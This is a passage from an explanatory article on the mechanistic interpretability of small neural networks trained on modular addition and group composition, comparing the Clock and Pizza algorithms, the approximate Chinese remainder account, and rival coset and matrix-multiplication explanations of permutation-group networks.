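| 1 + 6 = 7 | 0.26 | 105° | 210° | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 0 | none | none | 0 | 0.13 |

For 1 + 7, the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial and Pizza fails. The pairs (2, 8) and (3, 9) have the same midpoint, but their sums are 10 and 12, so no later step could recover the sum from the midpoint.

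With an odd *p* such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The repair is to use several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. Model A's three main circles had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. On the first, the midpoint of 0 and 26 is only 0.03 from the centre, but on the other two it is 0.53 and 0.34 away. Zhong and colleagues found that Model A got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 99.7% with all three. (Keeping the six largest principal components of the embedding, also three circles' worth, gave 91.4%, presumably because these are not quite the same three.)

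A second repair, called an accompanying pizza, uses another circle at twice the frequency. On a dial with doubled frequency, 1 and 7 are both at 60°, and so is their midpoint. The right answer, 8, is at 240° on the original dial, directly opposite, so the network only has to flip the sign. The same method works for 2 + 8, where both numbers go to 120° and the answer is at 300°. In a constant-attention network 600 passes into training, removing an accompanying circle reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. At the end of training, removing all of Model A's accompanying circles left its accuracy at 99.7%.

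### Evidence that Model A and Model B differ

Zhong and colleagues derived two measurements from the formulas. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a small change to *a*'s embedding and the same change to *b*'s embedding affect a logit. The effects are equal in Pizza, where only the sum of the embeddings matters, but generally differ in Clock, where the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, and it was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

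That result can rule out Clock, but it is weak evidence for Pizza in particular. Constant attention adds the embeddings by design, so Model A would have nearly symmetric gradients under almost any algorithm. (The symmetry isn't perfect because the second number's embedding also bypasses the attention layer.)

Distance irrelevance is more specific to Pizza. It is the variation in the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by the variation over all pairs. If the logit depends only on the difference, as in Pizza, the ratio is near 0. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. The researchers treat values up to 0.4 as typical of Pizza and higher ones as typical of Clock.

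They also isolated each of Model A's three circles and measured how well each formula predicted the logits for every combination of *a*, *b* and *c*. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. So Model A, which has constant attention, is the Pizza network. One sentence in the paper swaps the labels, but the paper's data and the rest of its text support this identification.

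The most direct evidence comes from the weights of a related network, an MLP that receives the sum of the two embeddings. For one of its circles, Zhong and colleagues wrote out the 44 neurons involved and fed in points at every angle *t* around the circle. The weighted sum of the neurons' outputs closely followed 8 cos(2*t* + 2), a wave that completes two cycles in one turn, as angle doubling requires.

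### Attention rate and width

Model A and Model B are two ends of a range. To explore the middle, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate α, which mixes each head's normal attention pattern *M* with a constant one *J*:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J.$$

A rate of 0 gives Model A's architecture and a rate of 1 gives Model B's. The researchers trained many one-layer networks with random rates, first at a fixed width of 128 and then at random widths from 32 to 512.

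Among networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates mostly produced Pizza and high rates mostly produced Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. The attention rate at which this transition occurred rose almost linearly with network width. The results were similar with a smoother activation function, with separate embeddings for the first and second numbers, and with an equals sign in the input.

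Zhong and colleagues explain this by the relative strength of attention and the linear layers. Attention provides the multiplication that Clock needs. Widening the network gives the linear layers longer vectors, but an attention weight is still a single number, so attention gains less. This explanation is plausible, though the sweep doesn't test it separately from other effects of width. Extrapolating from it, the researchers obtained a Pizza network after several tries at a width of 1,024 with fully normal attention. That network had a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which shows that networks with ordinary attention don't always learn Clock.

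Some networks near the boundary scored between the two types. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may be hybrids, in which some circles follow Clock and others Pizza. If so, no single algorithm describes such a network, and each circle would have to be classified separately. The method can also change during training. In one network with normal attention, a pattern like Pizza's appeared early and gradually disappeared.

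### Networks without circles

All these comparisons leave out most of the networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer runs that reached perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings. For networks with two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or formed a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left analyzing these networks to future work.

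However, the criterion for a circle was strict. The four largest principal components of the embedding had to match pure waves with an average score of at least 99.5%. A network with two circles of nearly equal size could fail because principal component analysis can mix them. Some of the rejected networks may therefore use a less tidy form of Clock or Pizza. The figures don't show that two-thirds of one-layer networks use a third algorithm, but the division into Clock and Pizza describes only a minority of the networks in the study.

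How the two numbers enter the network also matters. When Zhong and colleagues gave an MLP the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, its embeddings were less often circular and its distance irrelevance was very high. Its logits were similar to Clock's but didn't quite match them, even though it had no attention to multiply with.

### How the MLP doubles the angle

Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the neurons get from one to the other. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling mainly by computing the output for every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, set out to explain the step from the weights, using 151 networks with constant attention and *p* = 59. (Their summary of the earlier work reverses the attention rates, so that 1 means constant attention.)

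They found that nearly every neuron works with one main frequency and has a preferred direction. It responds most when the midpoint lies in that direction and not at all when the midpoint is on the other side of the circle. Its output weights then add a wave of scores over the candidate answers, which peaks at twice the angle of the preferred direction. For example, a neuron that prefers 75° on the dial adds most to the score for the answer 5, which is at 150°. The preferred directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, and the sum of the waves peaks at twice the angle of the midpoint.

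With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral that has an exact solution:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\varphi)\big]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Here φ sets a neuron's preferred direction. An MLP has a finite number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under the curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its activation and output wave set the height, and the size of its weights sets the width. The formula with absolute values is a coarse version of the same sum, with eight neurons at 45° intervals.

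In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also proved from the weights alone, without running every input, that the error was at most 48% to 70%. This bound is loose, but because it is below 100%, it shows that the explanation captures something real about the weights. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and its output, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons had different ones. In 78 of those 100 networks, the doubling of angles held closely at every main frequency.

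One of their results sits awkwardly with the earlier evidence. Although these were supposed to be Pizza networks, the logits of the main one fitted Clock's formula better, with an *R*² of 0.98 against 0.86 for Pizza. Zhong and colleagues had isolated single circles before fitting the formulas, whereas Yip and colleagues used the complete network. To find the reason, they split ReLU into two parts, since ReLU(*x*) = |*x*|/2 + *x*/2. The part with the absolute value fitted Pizza at 0.99 and Clock at 0.85, as expected. The remaining part is small but contributes

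$$-\cos(w(a-b))\,\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which favours the right answer when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite, just where Pizza is weakest. It comes from a secondary wave at twice the neuron's main frequency, which about 84% of neurons had. The formula has the same form as the one for an accompanying pizza. If this term were a third as strong as the main one, the factor multiplying the right answer would range from 0.33 to 0.71 as the distance between the inputs varied, instead of from 0 to 1. The logits would then depend much less on distance and look more like Clock's, although the network still averaged the embeddings and doubled the angle.

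A complete network's output pattern is therefore an unreliable guide to its internal steps, and distance irrelevance relies on that pattern. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) recomputed both of Zhong and colleagues' metrics on every combination of *a*, *b* and *c*. The original gradient measure had used a random sample of 100. Networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention had different average scores, but the scores overlapped, so neither metric always separated the two groups. The researchers also examined the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and found that the inputs to its MLP neurons formed the same filled disc as in the Pizza network. They use this to argue that both networks run one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*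 argues the same on other grounds.

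## Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) claim that MLPs and transformers trained on modular addition all implement the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They treat Clock and Pizza as two ways of carrying it out.

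### The theorem and its approximate version

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13. A number below 91 is then the only one with its particular pair of remainders after division by 7 and by 13. To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, one can therefore work with the small remainders. Modulo 7, the numbers are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10. The numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the numbers that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Only 10 is on both lists, so 10 is the answer. (The paper's main text misprints the 13 in its own example as 3, but its appendix has the right number.)

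Each of these lists is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value across a whole coset, such as 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60. A neuron whose input weights follow this wave responds only to the remainder modulo 6.

A prime modulus such as 67 has no cosets of this kind, and a wave of frequency 11 no longer repeats exactly. It starts at 1 and is 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.59 at 60. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers like this, each a fixed step *d* from the last, an approximate coset:

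$$\{c-k_1d,\ \ldots,\ c-d,\ c,\ c+d,\ \ldots,\ c+k_2d\}.$$

The members of an exact coset all have the same effect on the neuron, while neighbours in an approximate coset have similar effects.

The step depends on the frequency. With modulus 59 and frequency 15, it is 4, because 15 × 4 = 60, so each step of 4 moves the wave a full turn plus 1/59 of a turn. Reading the neuron's responses in the order 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on turns its fifteen oscillations into a single smooth wave. This reordering, which the researchers call remapping, gives every neuron a frequency of 1 and makes neurons from different networks comparable. After remapping, a neuron from an MLP looks much the same as one from each of the Pizza and Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues released.

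The account rests on a "simple neuron" model, in which the input to a neuron's activation function is

$$\cos\big(w(a-s_A)\big)+\cos\big(w(b-s_B)\big), \qquad w=2\pi f/n.$$

The neuron responds most strongly when *a* is *s_A* and *b* is *s_B*, or when each is a few steps of size *d* away. Its output weights form another wave of the same frequency, which peaks at the answer *s_A* + *s_B*.

A single frequency usually leaves several good candidates, and combining it with others separates them. The three main groups of neurons in one MLP trained modulo 91 had frequencies 35, 25 and 8. Since 35 is a multiple of 7, its wave depends only on the remainder modulo 13. When the right answer is 10, the six other numbers in the coset (23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88) score just as high on that wave. The other two frequencies share no factor with 91 and give only approximate cosets, but they separate 10 from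 those six numbers. If all three waves count equally, 10 scores 3 and none of the six scores more than 1.40. The next-highest scores after 10 are 2.41, for 54 and 57. The network finds the answer where several cosets overlap, as in the theorem, although most of these cosets are only approximate.

### How many frequencies a network needs

McCracken and colleagues model the score of each candidate answer as a sum of *m* cosines of equal height with randomly chosen frequencies. Their theorem states that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δ*m* if

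$$m > \frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For *n* = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 11.37/2.45, or about 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. The right answer then scores 5, and there is at least a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores below 4.5. A modulus ten times larger raises the bound by only 1.9. The ordinary theorem also uses at most a logarithmic number of parts, because *n* has at most log₂ *n* prime factors.

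The proof is partly heuristic because it approximates each cosine by a parabola near its peak and assumes that every frequency contributes equally. The values of ρ and δ are also free choices, so the theorem predicts a logarithmic curve but not its height. With ρ = 0.5 and δ ≈ 0.156, the bound is about 4.5 for moduli 89 and 91, close to the number of frequencies in the trained networks, but the researchers say it isn't clear which values of ρ and δ describe real networks best.

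The logarithmic curve closely fits the number of frequencies in both MLPs trained on moduli from 3 to 4,999 and transformers trained on moduli from 7 to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of two and other composite numbers. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues also report in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that the fitted constants are nearly identical for constant and ordinary attention.

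The one clear exception is MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn every possible frequency, about *n*/2 of them, even though a logarithmic number would be enough. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) independently reports the same for a modulus of 23, where 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

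### Whether the neurons are waves

To test the simple neuron model, McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves and checked whether the network still got every sum right. They tested networks of one to four layers, using ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. MLPs mostly kept their perfect accuracy. In transformers, simple waves fitted the first layer well, but fitting later layers also took terms in *a* + *b*, which require the kind of multiplication that attention performs in Clock.

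The model has other exceptions. Neurons in narrow networks often carry a weaker second frequency, which fades as the width grows from 512 to 16,384 neurons. In another experiment, about a quarter of the MLP runs contained neurons that mix several multiples of one frequency, but deleting these neurons barely affected accuracy in the network the researchers examined.

The same analysis may explain why some of the embeddings Zhong and colleagues found formed lines and looping curves. McCracken and colleagues attribute these shapes to plotting two principal components with different frequencies against each other. In the network trained modulo 91, the first two components both had frequency 35 and formed a circle, while the first and third, with frequencies 35 and 8, formed a looping curve. If this explanation holds generally, many of the networks without circles were ordinary ones whose plots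 paired components with different frequencies. McCracken and colleagues apply the explanation to all such embeddings, but their detailed plots come from a single network.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks built from square waves instead of cosine waves also solve the task perfectly as their width goes to infinity. A square wave is positive over the same stretch as a cosine, so a neuron that used a square wave could still activate on an approximate coset.

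That flexibility is also a weakness, because the definition of an approximate coset excludes very little. The run can have any length up to the whole set of numbers. A wave of frequency 15 modulo 59 that peaks at 0 is positive at 29 of the 59 numbers, and these 29 form one approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues prove that neurons activate on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that any sinusoidal neuron satisfies the theorem. The theorem therefore adds little to the finding that the neurons are sinusoidal.

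Their evidence about exact cosets has a similar problem. With modulus 66, networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, which the researchers call strong evidence for their account. Across 100,000 seeds with modulus 91, MLPs showed no such preference, just as with the prime modulus 89, and the researchers call this strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli. If the account can fit both results, neither is a strong test of it. A more specific finding is that networks with frequency 2 were less likely to also have frequency 1 or 4. The researchers compare this to the theorem's requirement that the factors have nothing in common, but any method that adds up waves would benefit from avoiding closely related frequencies.

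### The shape of the representations

In their later work on geometry, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim that Clock and Pizza networks represent their inputs in the same way. They compared four designs with modulus 59: transformers with constant or ordinary attention, and MLPs that receive the two embeddings either summed or side by side.

They prove that, under the simple neuron model and some assumptions about the phases *s_A* and *s_B*, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency can take only two shapes. If every neuron has the same phase for both numbers, only the sum of the two points on the circle matters:

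$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b).$$

These sums fill a disc, which is Pizza's disc of midpoints with twice the radius. If the phases are independent, the neurons retain all four coordinates (cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b), and the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives Clock's circle of summed angles, and the researchers conclude that the Clock circuit doesn't occur naturally.

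The proof can't establish this without the experiments, because its model of a simple neuron adds a term in *a* to a term in *b* and so excludes products of the two from the start. But the empirical evidence is fairly strong. In the groups of neurons the researchers plotted, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance for both kinds of transformer and for the MLP that receives a sum. The MLP with side-by-side embeddings needed four dimensions, each capturing about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

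They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. Neurons with equal phases should peak where *a* = *b*. The researchers compared how far the peaks were from that line using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions. Constant and ordinary attention were 0.07 apart, while ordinary attention was 0.39 from the summing MLP and 0.57 from the side-by-side one. All the differences were statistically significant, including the one between the two kinds of attention.

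A topological test gave similar results. It counts the connected pieces, loops and enclosed spaces in a cloud of points. A disc has no loops, a circle has one and a torus has two. Across 100 seeds for each design and depth, the points in the first layer usually formed a disc in both kinds of transformer and in the summing MLP, and a torus in the side-by-side MLP. Later layers tended towards a circle, on which position depends only on *a* + *b*. On this view, the network does compute Clock's circle, but only after the MLP has started processing, not straight after attention, where Clock places it.

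Some results fit the claim less well. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few first-layer neurons in transformers with ordinary attention combine a simple wave with a term that requires multiplication. They describe attention as a weak non-linearity, so it does some of the multiplication that Clock assigns to it. Nanda and colleagues had also found such products in the output of two attention heads. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that the two kinds of transformer were 0.775 apart on gradient symmetricity, one of Zhong and colleagues' two measures. Their table labels this a very strong difference, although their text describes the transformers as very close on every measure. But the transformer with constant attention was even farther (1.27) from the summing MLP, and both of those designs add the embeddings, so a large distance on this measure is poor evidence of a different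 algorithm.

### Implementation detail or different algorithm

McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two versions of breadth-first search, a method that explores a network of connected nodes by visiting all of a node's neighbours before moving further out. One might use a linked list and the other a queue, but both run the same algorithm.

The comparison works because the choice doesn't change the order of visits. Replacing the queue with a stack, which returns the newest item first, would change that order and turn the method into depth-first search. So a lower-level difference is an implementation detail only if it doesn't change the steps in the description. For Clock and Pizza, the step is using each frequency to narrow the answer to an approximate coset. Clock does this equally well for every pair of inputs, but Pizza can't do it at a frequency where the two numbers are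 nearly opposite on the circle, so it has to rely on its other frequencies.

The approximate remainder theorem doesn't distinguish these pairs from others, so it can't predict which sums will have weak logits. Its bound on the number of frequencies also assumes that all frequencies contribute equally, which is false for these pairs in a Pizza network. The margin it guarantees may therefore fail on exactly the sums where a Pizza network's logits are weakest.

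This is a good reason to keep a more detailed description, but not necessarily the division into Clock and Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the logits depended on *a* − *b* in both kinds of transformer and in the summing MLP, but not in the side-by-side MLP. Its torus has no points near the centre, so there are no pairs for which the whole group of neurons is weak. The shape formed by the first layer, disc or torus, seems to predict weak logits better than whether a transformer has ordinary attention. The approximate remainder theorem covers both shapes, so it loses this prediction too.

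Working out how many neurons each frequency needs takes still more detail, and McCracken and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't give this number. A study by He and colleagues comes closer by examining how the neurons' phases fit together. Its networks had the same doubled angles and evenly spread directions that Yip and colleagues had reported. The study adds that the even spread matters because it makes the noise in individual neurons' signals cancel when they are summed, leaving the right answer.

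| Question | Approximate remainder theorem | Disc or torus | Phases of individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the number of frequencies grow with the modulus? | Logarithmically, except in the simplest MLPs | No prediction | No prediction |
| Which pairs of inputs have weak logits? | No prediction | Nearly opposite pairs for a disc, none for a torus | Same prediction, with the size of the effect |
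| Where does the network combine *a* and *b* non-linearly? | No prediction | Mostly in the MLP | In each neuron's activation function |
| Why does the noise from single neurons cancel? | No prediction | No prediction | Evenly spread phases |

Clock and Pizza networks are the same in the first column and nearly the same in the second, so the measurements support treating them as one algorithm on these architectures. However, the three papers that argue for unification share most of their authors, and the independent results from He and colleagues cover MLPs, not attention. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group operation, partly because other researchers had found coset circuits in networks that compose permutations, but they tested only modular addition themselves.

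## Group composition: rival explanations of the same kind of network

Modular addition is a special case of combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into a third. It has an identity element, which leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The ways of reordering a row of objects also form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. In 2023, two teams analyzed nearly identical networks trained on reorderings and reported different algorithms.

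Three objects have six reorderings, counting the one that leaves them alone. Three of the others swap two objects, and two rotate all three. The result of doing two reorderings can depend on which comes first. Swapping the last two places and then the first two turns ABC into ACB and then CAB, but the opposite order gives BAC and then BCA. By convention, *ab* means "do *b*, then *a*".

A representation assigns a matrix to each reordering so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the reorderings. For three objects, we can put the three places at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with the first at the top and the others following anticlockwise. Each swap is then a reflection of the triangle, and each rotation turns it by 120° one way or the other. If *a* swaps the first two places and *b* swaps the last two, their matrices multiply to

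$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.87\\-0.87&-0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&-0.87\\0.87&-0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which is an anticlockwise turn of 120°, the matrix for CAB. A simpler representation, called the sign, gives each reordering a single number, 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Both are irreducible, meaning that they don't split into smaller representations.

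### Composition by multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine group elements by multiplying these matrices. Writing ρ(*a*) for the matrix of *a*, their algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) in the embeddings.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(*ab*).
3. For each candidate answer *c*, multiply by the matrix for the inverse of *c* and take the trace, which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal:

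$$\text{score}(c)=\text{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)=\text{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}).$$

If *c* is the right answer, its inverse cancels *ab* and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the example above, where the right answer is CAB, the scores are as follows:

| Candidate *c* (its effect on ABC) | Triangle representation | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAB | 2 | 1 | 3 |
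| ABC | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| BCA | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| ACB, BAC or CBA | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The triangle representation is enough to identify the right answer. The sign representation alone leaves three candidates tied, but adding it to the triangle representation increases the right answer's lead from 2 to 3. Clock is the special case of this algorithm for modular addition, where the matrices are rotations, each frequency is a separate representation, and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

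The main test was a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on S₅, the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects. Its embeddings used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions. One direction encoded the sign representation, and the other 16 encoded the entries of 4 × 4 matrices from the "standard" representation, the five-object version of the triangle. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part reduced the loss by 70%.

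The evidence about the multiplication was less complete. Chughtai and colleagues recovered ρ(*ab*) from the neurons' outputs, and removing the standard representation's ρ(*ab*) raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But they worked out how the neurons multiply only for the sign representation, where multiplying just requires detecting whether two signs agree. They expected multiplication of larger matrices to work similarly.

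### One method, different representations

Chughtai and colleagues then analyzed 56 networks, covering seven groups, two architectures (an MLP and a transformer) and four seeds for each combination. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all reorderings of five and of six objects, and the 60 even reorderings of five objects. They concluded that all the networks used the algorithm they had proposed.

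But the networks differed in which representations they used, even when only the seed changed. Two of the four MLPs trained on S₅ learned the sign and then the standard representation. A third also learned a five-dimensional representation. The fourth learned the sign, a different four-dimensional representation, the standard one and finally another five-dimensional one. Two of the MLPs trained on even reorderings learned the same three-dimensional and five-dimensional representations in opposite orders.

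The number of representations depended on the architecture as well as the seed. For addition modulo 113, the MLPs used 10 to 15 frequencies and the transformers used three or four. This mixed result led Chughtai and colleagues to accept weak universality and reject the strong form.

The algorithm fits the four MLPs trained on S₅ less well, with the traces explaining between 39% and 85% of the variance in the logits. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the rest to ReLU neurons, which can multiply only approximately and leave unwanted terms behind.

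### Composition by cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated this setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), with 128 networks for five objects and 100 for six. They noticed that the input a neuron received from *a*, or from *b*, took only a few distinct values, and that the reorderings that gave the same value formed a coset of some subgroup. With three objects, for example, the two reorderings that leave the last place alone form a subgroup. One way of dividing the group into cosets of this subgroup sorts the reorderings by where they send the object in the last place.

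Neurons like these can combine reorderings without multiplying matrices. Suppose a neuron has to detect whether *ab* moves the object in the first place to the third. This happens only if *b* puts that object in the place from which *a* fills the third. The neuron can check this if its weights assign numbers to the places, such as 1, 0 and −1 for the first, second and third. It subtracts the number of the place where *b* puts the object from the number of the place from which *a* fills the third. The difference is zero only if the places match.

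In the running example, *b* doesn't move the object in the first place (1) and *a* doesn't move the object in the third place (−1), so the difference is −2. ReLU turns this into 0, but a partner neuron with the opposite signs outputs 2. An output above zero from either neuron means that *ab* doesn't make this move, so the network can lower the scores of BCA and CBA, the two candidates that do. Enough comparisons of this kind leave only CAB.

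With five objects, there are 25 possible moves to check. The networks also used other subgroups, including one with 20 members. Every network had at least two neurons for the sign, for which the cosets are the even and the odd reorderings. Stander and colleagues searched all the subgroups for the best match to each neuron. In over 99% of neurons, the input varied less within cosets than overall, and in most of those it barely varied within cosets. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects and reduced it to 98% or 99% in the other two.

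### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

Stander and colleagues argued that the logits can't be used to decide between the accounts. In the three-object case, for example, checking moves amounts to counting the objects that *c* and *ab* put in the same place. The right answer scores 3, the three candidates that differ from it by one swap score 1, and the other two score 0. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 0 and −1, which are the traces in the table. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between shared cosets and traces, so a network could produce the logits expected from matrix multiplication without multiplying matrices.

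Stander and colleagues therefore relied on evidence from inside the network. One piece of evidence was the few distinct values, which the matrix algorithm does not predict. Neurons that responded to the same coset also had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81%. The correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were merely of the same type, although these neurons often used the same representation. They also could not find representation matrices in the embeddings, or matrix multiplication in the neurons, except for the sign representation.

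They also altered the networks in ways that should have predictable effects if the networks use a coset circuit. Reversing the sign of the input from either *a* or *b* alone should stop matching values from cancelling, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. Reversing both should be harmless, and it was. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, so that a neuron responds to any mismatch, cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

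These interventions turned out to be weak evidence. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on networks that add modulo 53, which have no exact cosets to use because 53 is prime. Every intervention had the same kind of effect as before, including the drop in loss with absolute values. In McCracken and colleagues' later account, such networks use approximate cosets, so the control is less clean than it seemed in 2024. Even so, predictions that hold for networks without exact cosets can't establish that other networks use exact cosets.

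### An account that covers both

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. In the three-object case, this structure is the set of the triangle's corners. Each of the six matrices turns or reflects the triangle onto itself, so it sends every corner to a corner. The matrices in the standard representation of S₅ similarly permute five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

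A network that uses this structure has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of corners *u* and *v*. Up to scaling, the neurons for one representation jointly give candidate *c* the score

$$-\sum_{u,v}\big(u\cdot\rho(c)v\big)\ \text{ReLU}\big[\,u\cdot\rho(a)p-p\cdot\rho(b)v\,\big],$$

where *p* is a fixed direction that all these neurons share. Projecting the corners onto *p* gives each place its number. The two terms inside the ReLU cancel when *ab* moves corner *v* to corner *u*, which is the same comparison as in the coset account. If they don't cancel and the neuron is active, its output weight lowers the score of every candidate that would make this move and raises the others.

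Both earlier observations follow from this formula. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the weights are combinations of the entries of a representation's matrices. Stander and colleagues had found that the weights take only a few values, which the formula explains because there are only a few corners. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they have this form, and that neither property alone guarantees it.

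The formula also fills gaps in both accounts. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply larger matrices. The coset account didn't specify which numbers the neurons should assign or what their output weights should be, and many choices consistent with it would give wrong answers. Wu and colleagues add that ranking representations by the number of corners they need matches the order of how often networks learn them, while ranking them by dimension does not.

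For three objects, if *p* assigns the places the values 1, 0 and −1, the right answer scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5 and the other three score −1. The right answer has the highest score, but the scores aren't traces. The trace formula would explain 80% of their variance. This may be part of the reason traces explained only some of the variance in the logits of real networks.

### Explanations as proofs of accuracy

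Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its performance with less work than running it on every input. Their procedure is:

1. Build an idealized copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the copy's score for the right answer exceeds its best wrong score. In this account, the scores depend only on how *c* differs from *ab*, so the margin is the same for every pair of inputs and one pair is enough to find it.
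3. For each pair of inputs, calculate from the weights an upper limit on how far the differences between the real network and the copy could reduce this margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit. The real network must get all of these right.

The resulting bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong. But a bad explanation produces a copy that differs so much from the real network that the bound falls towards zero.

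They trained 100 networks on S₅. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of them and 0% for about half, although the actual accuracy of those networks was close to 100%. Calculating a bound took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run a network on all 14,400 pairs. The difference is small here, but the time to calculate the bound grows with the square of the group's size, while the time to run every pair grows with the cube.

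A similar procedure based on the coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network. This is not strong evidence against the account, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a calculation, and they concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. Although a high bound strongly supports an explanation, a low one may only mean that the proof was poor.

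They found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from their own account. In some, the direction *p* varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, so training may have stopped at a poor solution. In others, neurons for some pairs of corners were missing. The average bound for the remaining 55 networks was 91.7%. For the even reorderings of five objects, 78% of networks departed from the account.

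### Differences between networks and between interpreters

The two 2023 papers explained the same kind of network differently, one in terms of matrix multiplication and the other in terms of cosets, because each described part of its structure. Wu and colleagues found both patterns of weights in every network they examined, so the disagreement does not show that some networks multiply matrices and others use cosets. When two papers report different algorithms for the same task, it is worth applying both analyses to the same network before concluding that networks vary.

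The choice of terms also affects how much variety a survey finds. Stander and colleagues report that circuits for one type of subgroup, with ten members, used one representation in some runs and a different one in others. Classifying these circuits by representation would give two kinds of circuit, but classifying them by coset would give only one.

Some of the variety is real, however, because even under the unified account, networks with different seeds use different representations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still learn which ones a network uses only after training it. Theoretical work has begun to address what determines this. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that a simplified two-layer network learns representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for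 Group Composition* (2026) studies the same question for arbitrary finite groups.

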